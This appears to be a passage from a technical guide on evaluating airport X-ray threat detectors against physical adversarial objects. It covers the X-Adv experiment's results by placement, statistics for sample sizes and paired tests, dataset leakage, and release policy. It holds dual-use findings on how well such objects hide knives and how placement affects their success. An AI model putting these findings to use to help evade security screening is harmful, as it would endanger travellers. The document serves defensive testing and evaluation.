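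If attacked bags take longer to process than their paired versions when neither has triggered an alarm, the test is probably no longer secret because staff have recognised the attacked bags.

### Repeat scans and complete logs

Without repeat scans, a team cannot tell whether a miss was a stable result or an accident of one scan. The value of a repeat depends on what the team changes beforehand. Vahčič and colleagues scanned one simulant ten times in a day, and its density and effective atomic number varied by less than 0.2 per cent. Scanner noise was therefore small in that case, though it might still push a score close to the alarm threshold across it. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions with the white paper. In 14 of the conditions, the detector made either 500 detections or none, so hundreds of nearly identical images provided little more information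 than one would have. The team should therefore turn or repack the bag before most repeats.

The log should have a separate line for each scan, with the time, bag number, added object, its position, threshold and response. The National Research Council recommends automatic recording, manual notes by independent observers, and daily signatures from all parties. It also suggests testing the planned analysis on artificial data before the test, while it is still easy to add a missing column. The team may depart from the plan if it documents the reasons, but it may not change the original hypotheses or pass criteria. For an attack test, the log should also include the images and the detector's boxes and scores, so that another analyst can check what caused each alarm.

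Some scans will go wrong, and someone has to decide which to discard. At the TSA, a review group can mark a record as valid, as usable only for certain analyses, as needing investigation or as "no test". This protects the data from equipment faults but can introduce bias, because people find it easier to doubt a result they dislike. The group should therefore decide without seeing whether the detector found the item. A higher discard rate for adversarial objects than for controls is a clear warning sign of this bias.

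### The 2023 experiment

The physical test in the X-Adv study followed some of these steps and omitted others. Liu and colleagues made 16 adversarial objects, which their software had designed using one copy of the DOAM detector. Workers scanned the objects on a commercial machine with belongings borrowed from staff and students, producing 80 attack images. The researchers then ran these images through three detectors they had trained themselves on scans from the same type of machine. One of the detectors was another copy of DOAM.

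They tested three kinds of placement: the most damaging position the software could find, slight shifts and turns from that position, and random positions anywhere in the case. The table gives the mAP for each, with the percentage of the digital attack's effect that remained.

| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| Digital attack | 30.28 | 27.18 | 29.56 |
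| Physical attack, chosen placement | 33.16 (95%) | 24.67 (104%) | 29.46 (100%) |
| Physical attack, small shifts | 50.97 (66%) | 57.38 (56%) | 51.38 (67%) |
| Physical attack, random placement | 76.17 (25%) | 75.57 (29%) | 77.26 (28%) |

For DOAM, the digital attack lowered mAP by 61.07 points, and the physical attack with chosen placement lowered it by 58.19 points, or 95 per cent as much.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the physical attacks were weaker than the digital ones. This holds for every result with small shifts or random placement, but with chosen placement it holds only for DOAM. The physical attack was 2.5 points stronger against Faster R-CNN, and the two were practically equal against LIM. With so few images, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The safest reading is that a well-placed object was about as effective in the scanner as on the computer.

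The objects kept almost all of their effect through manufacture and scanning, even though the researchers had calibrated their software on a different scanner model. This is worrying because it suggests that a scanner's secret image processing won't spoil an attack by itself. Movement caused most of the loss. Small shifts removed between a third and almost half of the effect, and random placement removed nearly three quarters.

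### How much control a traveller has

Passengers pack their own bags, so they have some control over where things lie. But an ordinary traveller has no X-ray image to use in searching for the best position, and cannot stop the contents from moving afterwards. The figures for chosen placement therefore apply to something close to a worst case, an attacker with private access to a similar scanner. Those for random placement apply to someone who has the objects but doesn't know where to put them. Most real attempts would probably fall between these cases, and an average of the two figures would not represent either attacker.

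Ordinary clutter could also explain a large part of the damage from randomly placed adversarial objects, perhaps more than half of it for Faster R-CNN. In the scanner, these objects lowered DOAM's mAP by 15 points and Faster R-CNN's by 20. In the digital tests, a plain control object lowered DOAM's by about 6 points and Faster R-CNN's by about 12. The comparison is rough, because the images and the training were different.

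Knowing the exact prohibited item mattered less than placement. When Liu and colleagues put objects designed for other kinds of item into the bags, DOAM's mAP fell to 45.52. That drop was 75 per cent of the digital effect, so an attacker would not need to design a new object for each type of knife. But the effect varied between items. With chosen placement, DOAM's average precision fell by 18 points for scissors and by 80 for one type of knife, so a test limited to scissors would have made the attack look fairly harmless.

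### What the test left out

Compared with the full procedure, the experiment has several gaps.

| Step | What the researchers did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Control objects | Reported none in the scanner tests | How much of the damage was ordinary clutter |
| Detector | Used their own research detectors | How the manufacturer's software would have responded |
| Bags | Filled fabric and plastic boxes with borrowed items | Whether real luggage gives the same result |
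| Machines | Used one type of scanner | Whether the objects work on other models or on CT |
| Repeat scans | Described none | Whether the same bag would give the same result again |
| Secrecy | Did not say what the workers knew | Whether the workers treated attacked bags differently |
| Harmless bags | Gave no separate results | Whether the objects themselves would cause alarms |
| Outcome | Reported mAP | How many bags would have gone through without an alarm |

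The test bags were probably easier for the detectors than real luggage. Without an attack, the three detectors scored between 91 and 96, while the same designs scored 65 to 74 on the public OPIXray images. Some of the difference must come from training on the team's own scans and from having four categories of item instead of five, but loosely filled boxes are also easier to read than full suitcases. The lack of clutter could have made the attack look stronger or weaker, since clutter can cover either the adversarial object or the knife.

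Liu and colleagues report 80 attack images in total but do not state how many belong to each placement. If they divided the images equally, each result rests on about 27 images, or roughly seven for each category of item. They also give the size of the small shifts in pixels rather than centimetres, so another laboratory could not reproduce the movement inside a real bag.

No screener looked at the images in these tests, so the results do not show whether a person would still have recognised the prohibited items. That matters in lanes where screeners view every image.

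Control objects would have been the easiest missing part of the test to add. The team already had the bags, the scanner and the positions, so it needed only some plain objects and one more scan for each attack image.

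## How many scans are enough and how to read the result

If a detector alarms on all 20 attacked bags in a test, its probability of detection could still be well below 100 per cent, because a detector that misses some attacked bags can alarm on 20 in a row by chance. *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* therefore distinguishes the observed alarm rate from the probability of detection, which a team can only estimate. The two can differ widely when the test includes few scans.

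### When the detector misses nothing

If the probability of detection is p and the scans are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. A detector with a p of 0.9 gets through 20 scans without a miss 12 per cent of the time, so 20 clean scans are weak evidence that p is above 0.9. The chance falls to 5.2 per cent for 28 scans and 4.7 per cent for 29. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a detector whose p is only 0.9, so they need 29 scans without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is higher. According to ASTM's *Data Points*, the aerospace industry uses the same 29-out-of-29 rule to qualify inspectors.

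Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the general formula for contraband detectors. For a confidence level C, the smallest possible number of scans is

n = log(1 − C) ÷ log p, rounded up.

The last column below assumes three minutes per scan, as in the earlier schedule.

| Probability of detection to show, at 95% confidence | Scans needed, with no misses | Time |
|---|---|---|
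| Above 90% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| Above 95% | 59 | 3 hours |
| Above 99% | 299 | 15 hours |

The 95 per cent measures the test's reliability. A detector at or below 90 per cent would pass the 29-scan test less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the detector in the laboratory is above 90 per cent, which would also depend on how good such detectors usually are.

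A team can also use the formula to estimate the highest miss rate compatible with a run of scans that had no misses. For 80 independent scans, solving p⁸⁰ = 0.05 gives a detection rate p of 0.963, so a miss rate of up to 3.7 per cent is compatible with the result.

A test with the minimum number of scans often fails good detectors. A detector with a true probability of detection of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 scans without a miss, and one at 99 per cent fails a quarter of the time. The team can reduce this risk by planning more scans and allowing some misses. With 61 scans and up to two misses allowed, a pass still shows a probability of detection above 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and a detector at 99 per cent now passes 98 per cent of the time. NIST guidance on radiation detectors recommends plotting such chances as a power curve before choosing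 the size of a test.

The team has to choose the number of scans in advance. One miss in 46 planned scans would also be enough to show a detection rate of 90 per cent. But if the team plans 29 scans, sees one miss and then extends the test to 46, a detector with a rate of exactly 90 per cent passes 7.2 per cent of the time, because it has had two chances to pass.

Estimating the probability of detection takes more scans than showing that it exceeds a minimum. According to the National Research Council protocol, a team needs 387 bags containing a threat to estimate a probability near 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, and about 470 to tell a detector at 90 per cent from one at 85 per cent.

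### Why 80 scans may be worth only 36

All these figures assume that scans are independent, but scans of the same object rarely are. If an adversarial object has a shape that the detector recognizes easily, the detector will probably catch it in all five of its scans, and the last four add little information. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on finding cracks in aircraft, counts only different cracks toward the sample size, however often someone inspects them. If an inspector misses one crack out of 29, inspecting the same specimens again does not produce a sample of 58.

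Survey statisticians use a less drastic correction. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains it for animals that live in herds. The design effect D measures how much information the grouping costs:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. When ρ is 0, observations from the same group are no more alike than observations from different groups, and when ρ is 1, observations within a group are identical. Dividing the total number of observations by D gives the effective sample size.

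As an illustration, suppose a team makes 80 scans without a miss, using 16 adversarial objects in five scans each. If the correlation within objects is 0.3, D is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The 80 scans are then worth about 36 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3.7 to 7.9 per cent. Other invented correlations give these results:

| Correlation within objects | Design effect | Effective number of scans | Upper limit on miss rate |
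|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 27 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 16 | 17.1% |

Stevenson reports that correlations above 0.4 are uncommon for animal and human diseases, but results from test objects may well be more strongly correlated. In the traffic sign tests, all three runs agreed for every combination of car, sign and attack, and the vase experiment mostly gave 500 detections or none. Assuming a value of 0.3 is therefore not especially pessimistic.

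A test with no misses can't be used to estimate the correlation between its results, because they are all the same. For health surveys, Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, use the full sample size in this case and send the estimate to a statistician for review. In a security test, that sample size would be the most optimistic choice. It is safer to take a correlation from a pilot test in which some attacks succeeded, or to report the limit for several correlation values, as in the table.

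The detector's confidence scores are also useful because they vary even when the alarm result is the same on every scan. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector that scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on all 80 scans came much closer to a miss than one that never scored below 0.9. For the same reason, AFGROW recommends at least 60 cracks when inspectors record only hits and misses, but 30 when they record the strength of the signal.

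Making more objects is usually better than scanning each one more often. With a correlation of 0.3, scanning 40 objects twice each would lower the limit to 4.8 per cent for the same 80 scans. The same applies to bags. Under the National Research Council protocol, scanning each bag six times reduces the number of bags needed from 387 to 65, but this assumes that repeat scans are independent. If the correlation within bags were 0.3, the margin of error would be 4.7 percentage points instead of 3.

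Most attack tests have several kinds of grouping, because the same objects, bags and scanners recur in different combinations. The simple formula covers only one kind of grouping. For more complicated designs, Stevenson recommends simulating the whole test many times, with assumed correlations, to see how much the results vary.

### Analysing paired layouts

A paired layout helps only if the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose a team packs 100 different bags with a knife and scans each one twice, once with a control object and once with an adversarial object in the same place. These are invented results:

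| | Alarm with adversarial object | No alarm with adversarial object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm with control object** | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| **No alarm with control object** | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The probability of detection was 82 per cent with the control and 73 per cent with the adversarial object. Both objects gave the same result in 85 of the bags, so those bags don't show which object is harder to detect. In the other 15, only the control was detected in 12 bags and only the adversarial object in 3. If the adversarial design made no difference, each of these 15 bags would have been equally likely to go either way.

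McNemar's test measures how surprising that is. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (12 − 3)² ÷ 15 = 5.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 5.4 or more about 2 per cent of the time. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than this approximation. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a version called mid-p for small and moderate samples, which also gives about 2 per cent here.

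If the team ignored the pairing and treated the scans as two separate sets of 100 bags, a difference this large would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and the team might wrongly dismiss the design's effect. The team should also report the size of the effect, which is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 100 pairs came from only 20 bags, each packed in five different ways, and that three bags accounted for all 12 misses caused by the adversarial object while a fourth accounted for the 3 in the other direction. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues that first calculates the net difference for each group, which here is a bag. With this test, the statistic falls from 5.4 to 1.4, a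 value that could easily arise by chance, even though the table of totals is the same.

### The average attack and the strongest attack

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 adversarial designs. Nineteen cause a miss in 2 per cent of scans, and one causes a miss in 60 per cent. The average miss rate is 4.9 per cent, which is a fair estimate for an attacker who picks a design at random. An attacker who knows which design works best will use only that one, so the estimate for that attacker is 60 per cent.

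Under the National Research Council protocol for explosives, the FAA gives each threat a weight and sets a minimum average probability of detection. This makes sense if someone can estimate how often each threat will occur. With adversarial objects, those frequencies depend on what attackers learn, so a high average can become misleading once one successful design is known. A report should give both the average and the result for the strongest attack found, and describe how the team searched for that attack.

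Picking the strongest attack from many candidates can inflate its measured miss rate. If a team scans 20 designs ten times each, and every design has a true miss rate of 10 per cent, some will cause no misses and others two or three, purely by luck. On average, the most successful design will cause about three misses in ten scans. If the team then reports a miss rate of 30 per cent for its strongest attack, that figure is three times the true rate because the team selected the luckiest result.

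The remedy is to choose the strongest design on one set of scans and measure it on another, with freshly packed bags. In this example, the second measurement would be around 10 per cent. The team should decide beforehand how many designs will go forward and should publish the second figure even if it is disappointing.

A second measurement corrects the exaggeration, but a different surrogate or a longer search might still have produced a stronger attack. The second figure is therefore a fair estimate for the chosen design, but it probably underestimates what the best-equipped attacker could achieve.

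### What 2 successes in 30 can show

The road tests on commercial cars produced 2 successes in 30 combinations, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 22 per cent for the success rate. If the true rate were 22 per cent, two or fewer successes would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the lower end of the interval, two or more would be just as rare.

Even that wide interval is too narrow, because it treats the 30 combinations as independent samples. They involved only four cars, and both successes were on the same car with the same kind of sign. Counting cars instead gives one vulnerable car in four, with an interval from about 1 to 81 per cent. The researchers also did not pick the cars or attacks at random, and no interval can measure how well they represent all cars or attacks.

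The results for single combinations are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance because the three runs never varied, and that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results. But an exact confidence interval can be calculated without variation. If the runs are independent, then at 95 per cent confidence, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63 per cent, and three successes with one as low as 37 per cent.

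Three runs for each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and the researchers estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. A scanner in a laboratory does not have that problem, so testers have less excuse for stopping at three scans.

The two successes are still unlikely to be luck. If every run had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 combinations would succeed three times in a row. The tests are good evidence that one car had a weakness, but they can't reliably show how common such weaknesses are.

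### When no attack succeeds

If every attacked bag raises an alarm, the laboratory first has to rule out weak attacks as the reason. It can do this by running the attacks on a system they should fool, such as the surrogate, using images from the scanner under test. If they fail there too, the laboratory can conclude very little about the detector.

If the attacks do work on the surrogate, the report can state an upper limit on the miss rate. For the illustration with 16 objects, it might read:

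> The configuration raised an APID alarm in all 80 scans of bags containing a knife and one of 16 adversarial objects. The objects were effective against the surrogate model. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between scans of the same object, the miss rate for objects made this way is below 7.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The limit applies to an average over objects like those in the test, so it does not rule out a rare object that works every time. If 1 in 100 designs worked every time, a test of 16 randomly chosen designs would include none of them 85 per cent of the time. The report should therefore not conclude that the detector is immune to adversarial objects, or extend the limit to attackers with better information, other software versions or other kinds of prohibited item.

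In a comparison with control objects, a difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. If the 15 disagreements in the paired example had split 9 to 6, the adversarial object would have lowered the probability of detection by 3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant by McNemar's test. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 11.

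Medical researchers handle this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept and then check whether the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. The earlier example claim allowed a loss of 5 percentage points compared with the control. If the measured loss is 3 points but the interval extends to 11, the laboratory should report that the test was too small to decide whether the claim holds.

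## Building and using attack datasets

An attack dataset is a labelled set of scans made under attack. If a laboratory spends three weeks packing and scanning bags and saves every scan with its labels, the developer can run the next software version on the same images in an afternoon. Developers can use the dataset to measure a detector or to improve one, but a scan is a poor test of a detector that has already learned from it.

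Saved scans test only the detector, not the whole configuration. They have already been through one scanner's image processing, so the laboratory can't use them to test a new version of that processing. Software written for another manufacturer's CT volumes may not be able to read them. The laboratory should therefore also keep the physical objects, which it can scan on any machine.

### How XAD works

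The main public example is XAD, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2023. Its training set has 4,537 scans without adversarial objects. For the test set, the team packed each of 210 layouts in a box and scanned it without adversarial objects, then with one, two, three and four of them. This produced 1,050 test images at five levels of severity, 840 of which contain adversarial objects.

Each layout has one clean scan and four attacked versions, which makes it a paired layout. Someone had to add objects to the box between scans, and Liu and colleagues do not report checking whether anything else moved.

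They trained a DOAM detector on the clean part and obtained these mAP scores on the test part:

| Adversarial objects | All items | Scissors | Folding knives | Straight knives | Utility knives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.74 | 96.29 | 86.98 | 84.86 | 98.84 |
| 1 | 72.98 | 79.25 | 61.32 | 69.30 | 82.04 |
| 2 | 50.10 | 66.47 | 33.79 | 60.84 | 39.29 |
| 3 | 30.83 | 55.76 | 18.59 | 41.15 | 7.82 |
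| 4 | 27.50 | 53.63 | 15.19 | 35.17 | 6.00 |

Each of the first three objects lowered the overall score by 19 to 23 points, and the fourth by only 3. Utility knives went from the easiest items to find to the hardest, while scissors kept more than half their score. An evaluator who tested only the strongest level could not tell a detector that fails at the first object from one that fails only at the third. Real improvements may also not show up when scores are near the bottom of the scale.

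However, each level of the scale adds an object, so ordinary clutter increases along with the attack. XAD has no matching scans with one to four control objects, so it is unknown how much of the 64-point fall the clutter caused. Adding a control scan at each level would raise the number of scans per layout from five to nine. At three minutes a scan, 210 layouts would take about 95 hours instead of 53.

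Users also can't measure a false alarm rate with XAD, because every image seems to contain a prohibited item. But the test set lists 210 items for 210 layouts, which suggests one item per bag. Users can therefore count missed bags at their own alarm threshold instead of relying on mAP, using the layout as the unit of analysis.

### What XAD leaves out

The four categories are scissors and three kinds of knife. Even among these blades, the loss at the highest level ranged from 43 to 93 points, so the results cannot predict the loss for guns or tools. As in the 80-scan experiment, the boxes held borrowed belongings instead of real luggage.

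All the attacks come from one method, and Liu and colleagues do not state how many different adversarial objects appear in XAD. If they reused the 16 from their 80-scan experiment, each would appear about 130 times across the test images. A detector trained on those images could learn to recognise those 16 shapes without becoming any better at resisting attacks that use other shapes.

They also used one type of scanner. *XSeg* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares images from several public datasets and finds that two look greenish overall, while a third has clearly different colours. *CRaFT-XDet* still lists reliable performance across different scanners as a critical challenge for X-ray detectors. Scanning 100 layouts on two machines would better support a claim about more than one machine than scanning 200 layouts on one.

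### Totals that do not add up

Some of Liu and colleagues' counts for XAD are inconsistent. They list 1,048 pairs of scissors in the training set and 54 in the test set, but give the total as 2,002 instead of 1,102, which looks like a typing error. The number of prohibited items in the training set is harder to settle, because the counts for the four categories add up to 4,574, the figures for items per image imply 4,610, and the text gives 4,830.

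Another mismatch, in the number of training images, could affect results. Liu and colleagues report that 4,069 training images contain one prohibited item, 234 contain two, 23 contain three and one contains four. These add up to 4,327, which is 210 fewer than the stated total of 4,537. The missing images can't be of harmless bags, because Liu and colleagues state in the same passage that every training image contains at least one prohibited item.

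The gap is exactly the number of test layouts. This may be a coincidence, or the total of 4,537 may include the clean scans from the test part. If only the count is wrong, the dataset is slightly smaller than stated and the scores are unaffected. If those scans are also in the training folder, a detector trained on that folder will have been trained on every test bag, and its score on clean scans will be too high. A user can check by counting the files and searching the training folder for each clean test scan.

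Users should do this before training any model, and should publish their own counts with their results. XSeg has the same problem as XAD. Gao and colleagues report training, validation and test sets that add up to 102,272 images, but they give the total as 98,644.

### Labels and records

For XAD, two groups of annotators labelled each image and a third group confirmed the labels. When a dataset includes a clean version of each attacked scan, annotators can label the clean scan first, check that the item has not moved, and then copy the bounding box to the attacked scans. This prevents a badly drawn box on a cluttered scan from being mistaken for an effect of the attack.

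To help users explain why a detector missed a knife, each scan needs a box around the knife, a note of whether the image is real or synthetic, and its entry from the test log, which identifies any added object and its position. The release notes from Liu and colleagues describe images, annotations and a text list for each part of XAD, but they don't mention a separate record of added objects or their positions. Without one, users can't check whether a single object caused most of the misses.

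The size of the prohibited item in the image is also worth recording. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues examined the errors of six detectors on three public datasets and found that missed items tended to be smaller than usual.

### Ordinary difficulty is a different measurement

Larger datasets contain difficult bags but no adversarial objects. *PIDray* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes 124,486 scans from airports, subway stations and railway stations, with twelve categories of prohibited item. Its test images are "easy" if they contain one prohibited item, "hard" if they contain several, and "hidden" if someone deliberately concealed the items.

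Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested six detectors, the best of which had an mAP of 90.6 on easy images, 89.6 on hard ones and 76.5 on hidden ones. Across all six, scores were 14 to 27 points lower on hidden images than on easy ones. One adversarial object in XAD lowered DOAM's score by 19 points, so simple concealment, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, may lower scores about as much.

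But PIDray's easy and hidden groups contain different bags. For guns, all six detectors did better on the hidden images, and the best scored 75.6 on hidden guns and 50.6 on easy ones. Hiding a gun should not make it easier to find, so the groups must differ in some other way, such as the guns themselves or how they lay in the bag. PIDray can show that a detector struggles with a group of images, but finding out why requires a matching clean image for each hidden one.

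XSeg has a wider range of items, with 98,644 images in 30 categories, and marks the exact outline of each item. To build it, Gao and colleagues combined three public datasets, including PIDray, with further images, then filtered out about a third of the 150,000 total. One filter measured abrupt changes in brightness and discarded nine in ten of the images above a limit, on the assumption that they were noisy. Scans of crowded bags also have many sharp edges, so the filter may have removed some of the most difficult ones. Anyone filtering an attack dataset should keep or discard whole layouts, because a filter that works on single images could remove the attacked scans and leave the clean scans of the same layouts.

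Ordinary datasets can provide the harmless bags that XAD lacks. *SIXray* (2019) describes 1,059,231 scans from subway stations, of which less than 1 per cent contain a prohibited item. Zhang and colleagues added 76,809 harmless scans to PIDray after finding that models trained mostly on bags with prohibited items made errors on bags without them. A developer can use such scans for training and for a first estimate of false alarms, but has to measure the false alarm rate of a particular configuration on bags scanned with that configuration. Ordinary scans cannot replace attacked ones, because nobody chose the contents of ordinary bags to exploit a neural network.

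### What synthetic scans can replace

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released 250 synthetic CT scans of carry-on bags, made by the company Cignal. In HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool*, the programme's manager, John Fortune, explains that few images of specially packed bags exist for training, and that developers must go through vetting to see them, which is prohibitive for some. Equipment manufacturers and outside AI developers can request the synthetic scans, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*.

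Newcomers can use the scans to start working in the right file format. Neither article mentions adversarial objects. The set is also small, so even a detector that made no errors on 250 independent scans could have an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

In the working paper that the United States presented at the regional meeting in June and ICAO published, the TSA proposes using synthetic images to train detectors and to "augment certification testing". It is also developing a strategy to check whether an algorithm responds to the threat itself or to irrelevant details. Physics-based images suit this check because a simulator could produce every version of a layout, including the controls and the harmless bags.

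If training and certification use the same simulator, a detector might learn features that appear only in that simulator's images, and would then do better in the certification test than at a checkpoint. The authority could reduce this risk by using a different simulator for the test, or by keeping real scans for the part that decides the outcome.

Once a laboratory has checked a simulator against real scans, synthetic images can replace much of the repetitive scanning needed to cover different angles, positions and levels of clutter. Claims about a particular machine still require real scans.

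### Leakage and hidden test scans

Leakage occurs when test images, or close copies of them, get into the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports it in most visual datasets, both within and between datasets. Models memorised near-identical images as well as exact copies.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines six datasets of images made from malicious software. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by between 5.3 and 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage, but had no measurable effect on the two with little or none.

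Attack datasets contain many near-duplicates by design. If XAD's 1,050 test images were split at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, more than 99 per cent of the new test images would have at least one near-duplicate in the training set. Michael and colleagues avoided this in Falcon-X by keeping each original scan and all its edited versions on the same side of the split. It also makes sense to keep each physical knife, suitcase or adversarial object on one side. Liu and colleagues do not say whether any knives in XAD's test set also appear in its training set.

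Software that searches for duplicates may be unreliable on X-ray images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that a common method, which reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint, flagged 93 per cent of the test images in a comparison set of chest X-rays. Chest X-rays look so alike that many have nearly the same fingerprint. Layout numbers recorded during packing are a safer way to keep twins together.

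Collections that reuse older datasets can also cause leakage between training and test data. A developer who trained on all of XSeg and then tested on PIDray would be testing partly on images the detector was trained on. Gao and colleagues kept the public datasets' original splits, which prevents this problem as long as users follow them.

The surest protection is to keep a set of layouts hidden from all developers. Developers send their software to the laboratory, which runs it on scans of these layouts and returns a score. A developer who submits fifty versions and keeps the best has still partly fitted the software to the hidden scans, so the laboratory should limit submissions and return only overall figures.

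DHS is considering something similar for a planned data platform. Its request for information, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DHS explores cloud data platform for open architecture security screening systems*, leaves open whether developers would run their code in a controlled cloud or download the data. Test scans would stay hidden only if developers ran their code in the cloud. The platform would also have version control and a log of who viewed or changed the data, which would help an assessor check whether a developer had already seen a test scan.

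### How a dataset ages

Even a dataset that never leaks becomes less useful as a test over time. The objects in XAD date from 2023, and attacks usually weaken when used against a different model. A newer detector may do well on XAD because it lacks the weakness those objects exploit, yet still have another that nobody has tried to exploit.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) includes a small experiment, unrelated to X-rays, that shows how large this gap can be. The researchers trained one simple model on a fixed set of attacks made against an earlier model, and another on attacks they recalculated throughout training. They attacked each model with examples made specifically for it. At the strongest setting, the attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the first model and 2 per cent against the second. These were digital attacks, so the percentages do not apply to scanners,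 but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that resists old attacks is protected from new ones.

A detector may therefore score higher on an old attack dataset because it is more robust, because the old objects are poorly suited to attacking it, or because its developer trained on them. Testing with new objects designed on a current surrogate helps to distinguish these explanations. In an invented example, version 1 of a product alarms on 60 per cent of the stored attacked bags and version 2 on 90 per cent. With new objects, the rates are 58 and 65 per cent, so only about 7 of the 30 points of improvement carried over to attacks the developer had not seen.

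Researchers who study digital attacks can update their tests continuously. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, an online ranking of attack methods by how close each comes to the best known result across many models. A physical dataset can't be updated as often, because every new object has to go through a scanner. A workable compromise is to keep one part of the dataset unchanged, so that results from different years stay comparable, and to add a new part with every major release of the detector. Each version needs a number and a date, which the test report should quote.

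As an attack dataset ages, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. A detector that misses knives in XAD's attacked scans today has a weakness that has been public since 2023, but the assessor learns much less if it finds them all.

### Open or restricted release

Open release lets outsiders check the work and brings in more developers. Anyone can find the inconsistent totals in XAD, for example, because Liu and colleagues published them. US Customs and Border Protection does not release data for outside developers to use openly, according to a presentation on cargo scanning published by ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University. The presentation argues that unrestricted datasets would let a larger community work on detection. Some researchers favour open release even for data on bombs. Counter-IED Report's *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive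 Device Detection* describes an open-access set of 17,360 X-ray images.

The case for restricting access is stronger for attacked scans than for ordinary ones. A collection of successful attacks shows which objects worked and which prohibited items they hid. Attackers could also use it to practise on their own surrogate model, and developers could train on scans that an assessor had reserved for testing.

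Licences are a weak safeguard. The dataset page for PIDray, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021), allows only academic use, but it also lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. An academic-only licence excludes law-abiding manufacturers, whose detectors most need testing, and does not stop a smuggler. Releasing data on request at least gives the owner a list of recipients. ROSE Lab does this with *SIXray-D Annotations*, a set of labels for the SIXray scans.

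Vetted membership gives companies access to data that an academic licence would deny them, but it may exclude the small developers for whom, in Fortune's view, vetting is already prohibitive. In September 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that a DHS laboratory was accepting members for a consortium that will share CT scans of bags and cargo, including data on concealed threat items. Each member signs a research agreement with the laboratory.

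Liu and colleagues have already released their attack code publicly and offer the XAD dataset through a separate download page. The code is more sensitive than the dataset because it can be used to produce new objects, while the images only show existing ones.

A laboratory can set different release rules for different parts of a new dataset. It can publish the clean scans, control scans, exact counts and test method, which are valuable to outsiders and of little use to an attacker. It should share attacked scans that defeat a product in service only with the product's developer and the security authority, at least until an update has fixed the weakness. It should keep the hidden test scans to itself. Outsiders then have to trust a score they cannot reproduce, but the laboratory can still tell them how many layouts and different objects it used and when it made the scans.

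## Repairing the detector and testing it again

When a detector fails an attack test, its developer can retrain it or add a second program that looks for attacks, and the airport can change its procedures. New software is a new configuration and needs its own test, using both the old attacks and new ones.

### Adding attack-like shapes to the training images

The easiest repair is data augmentation, in which developers alter some training images so that the detector learns from more varied examples. In 2023, Liu and colleagues pasted one to four plain coloured patches at random into X-ray images and trained the DOAM detector on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. They kept the labels the same, so the detector had to learn to find a knife despite the extra shapes.

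The repair raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.05 to 46.69, while its score on clean images stayed at about 74. This closed a little under half of the gap between the two scores.

Some of that gain may not come from the patches. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they designed new adversarial objects for the repaired detector. If they reused objects designed for the old one, retraining alone could have weakened the attack, since adversarial objects are usually less effective against a model they were not designed for. The unrepaired DOAM scored 44.37 against objects designed for the SSD detector, only about 2 points below the repaired version. A developer can check for this effect by retraining the detector without the patches and testing it with the same objects.

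### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the detector throughout its training and teaches it the right answer each time. The standard formula is

minimise over θ: the average over all images of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct labels and boxes, and f is the detector, with adjustable numbers θ. L measures the detector's error. The inner step looks for the permitted change δ that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error. The attacks have to change as the detector improves.

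This makes adversarial training slow. Liu and colleagues needed 68 seconds for ten images. At that rate, a single pass through OPIXray's training images would take 13 hours on one graphics card, and training normally takes many passes.

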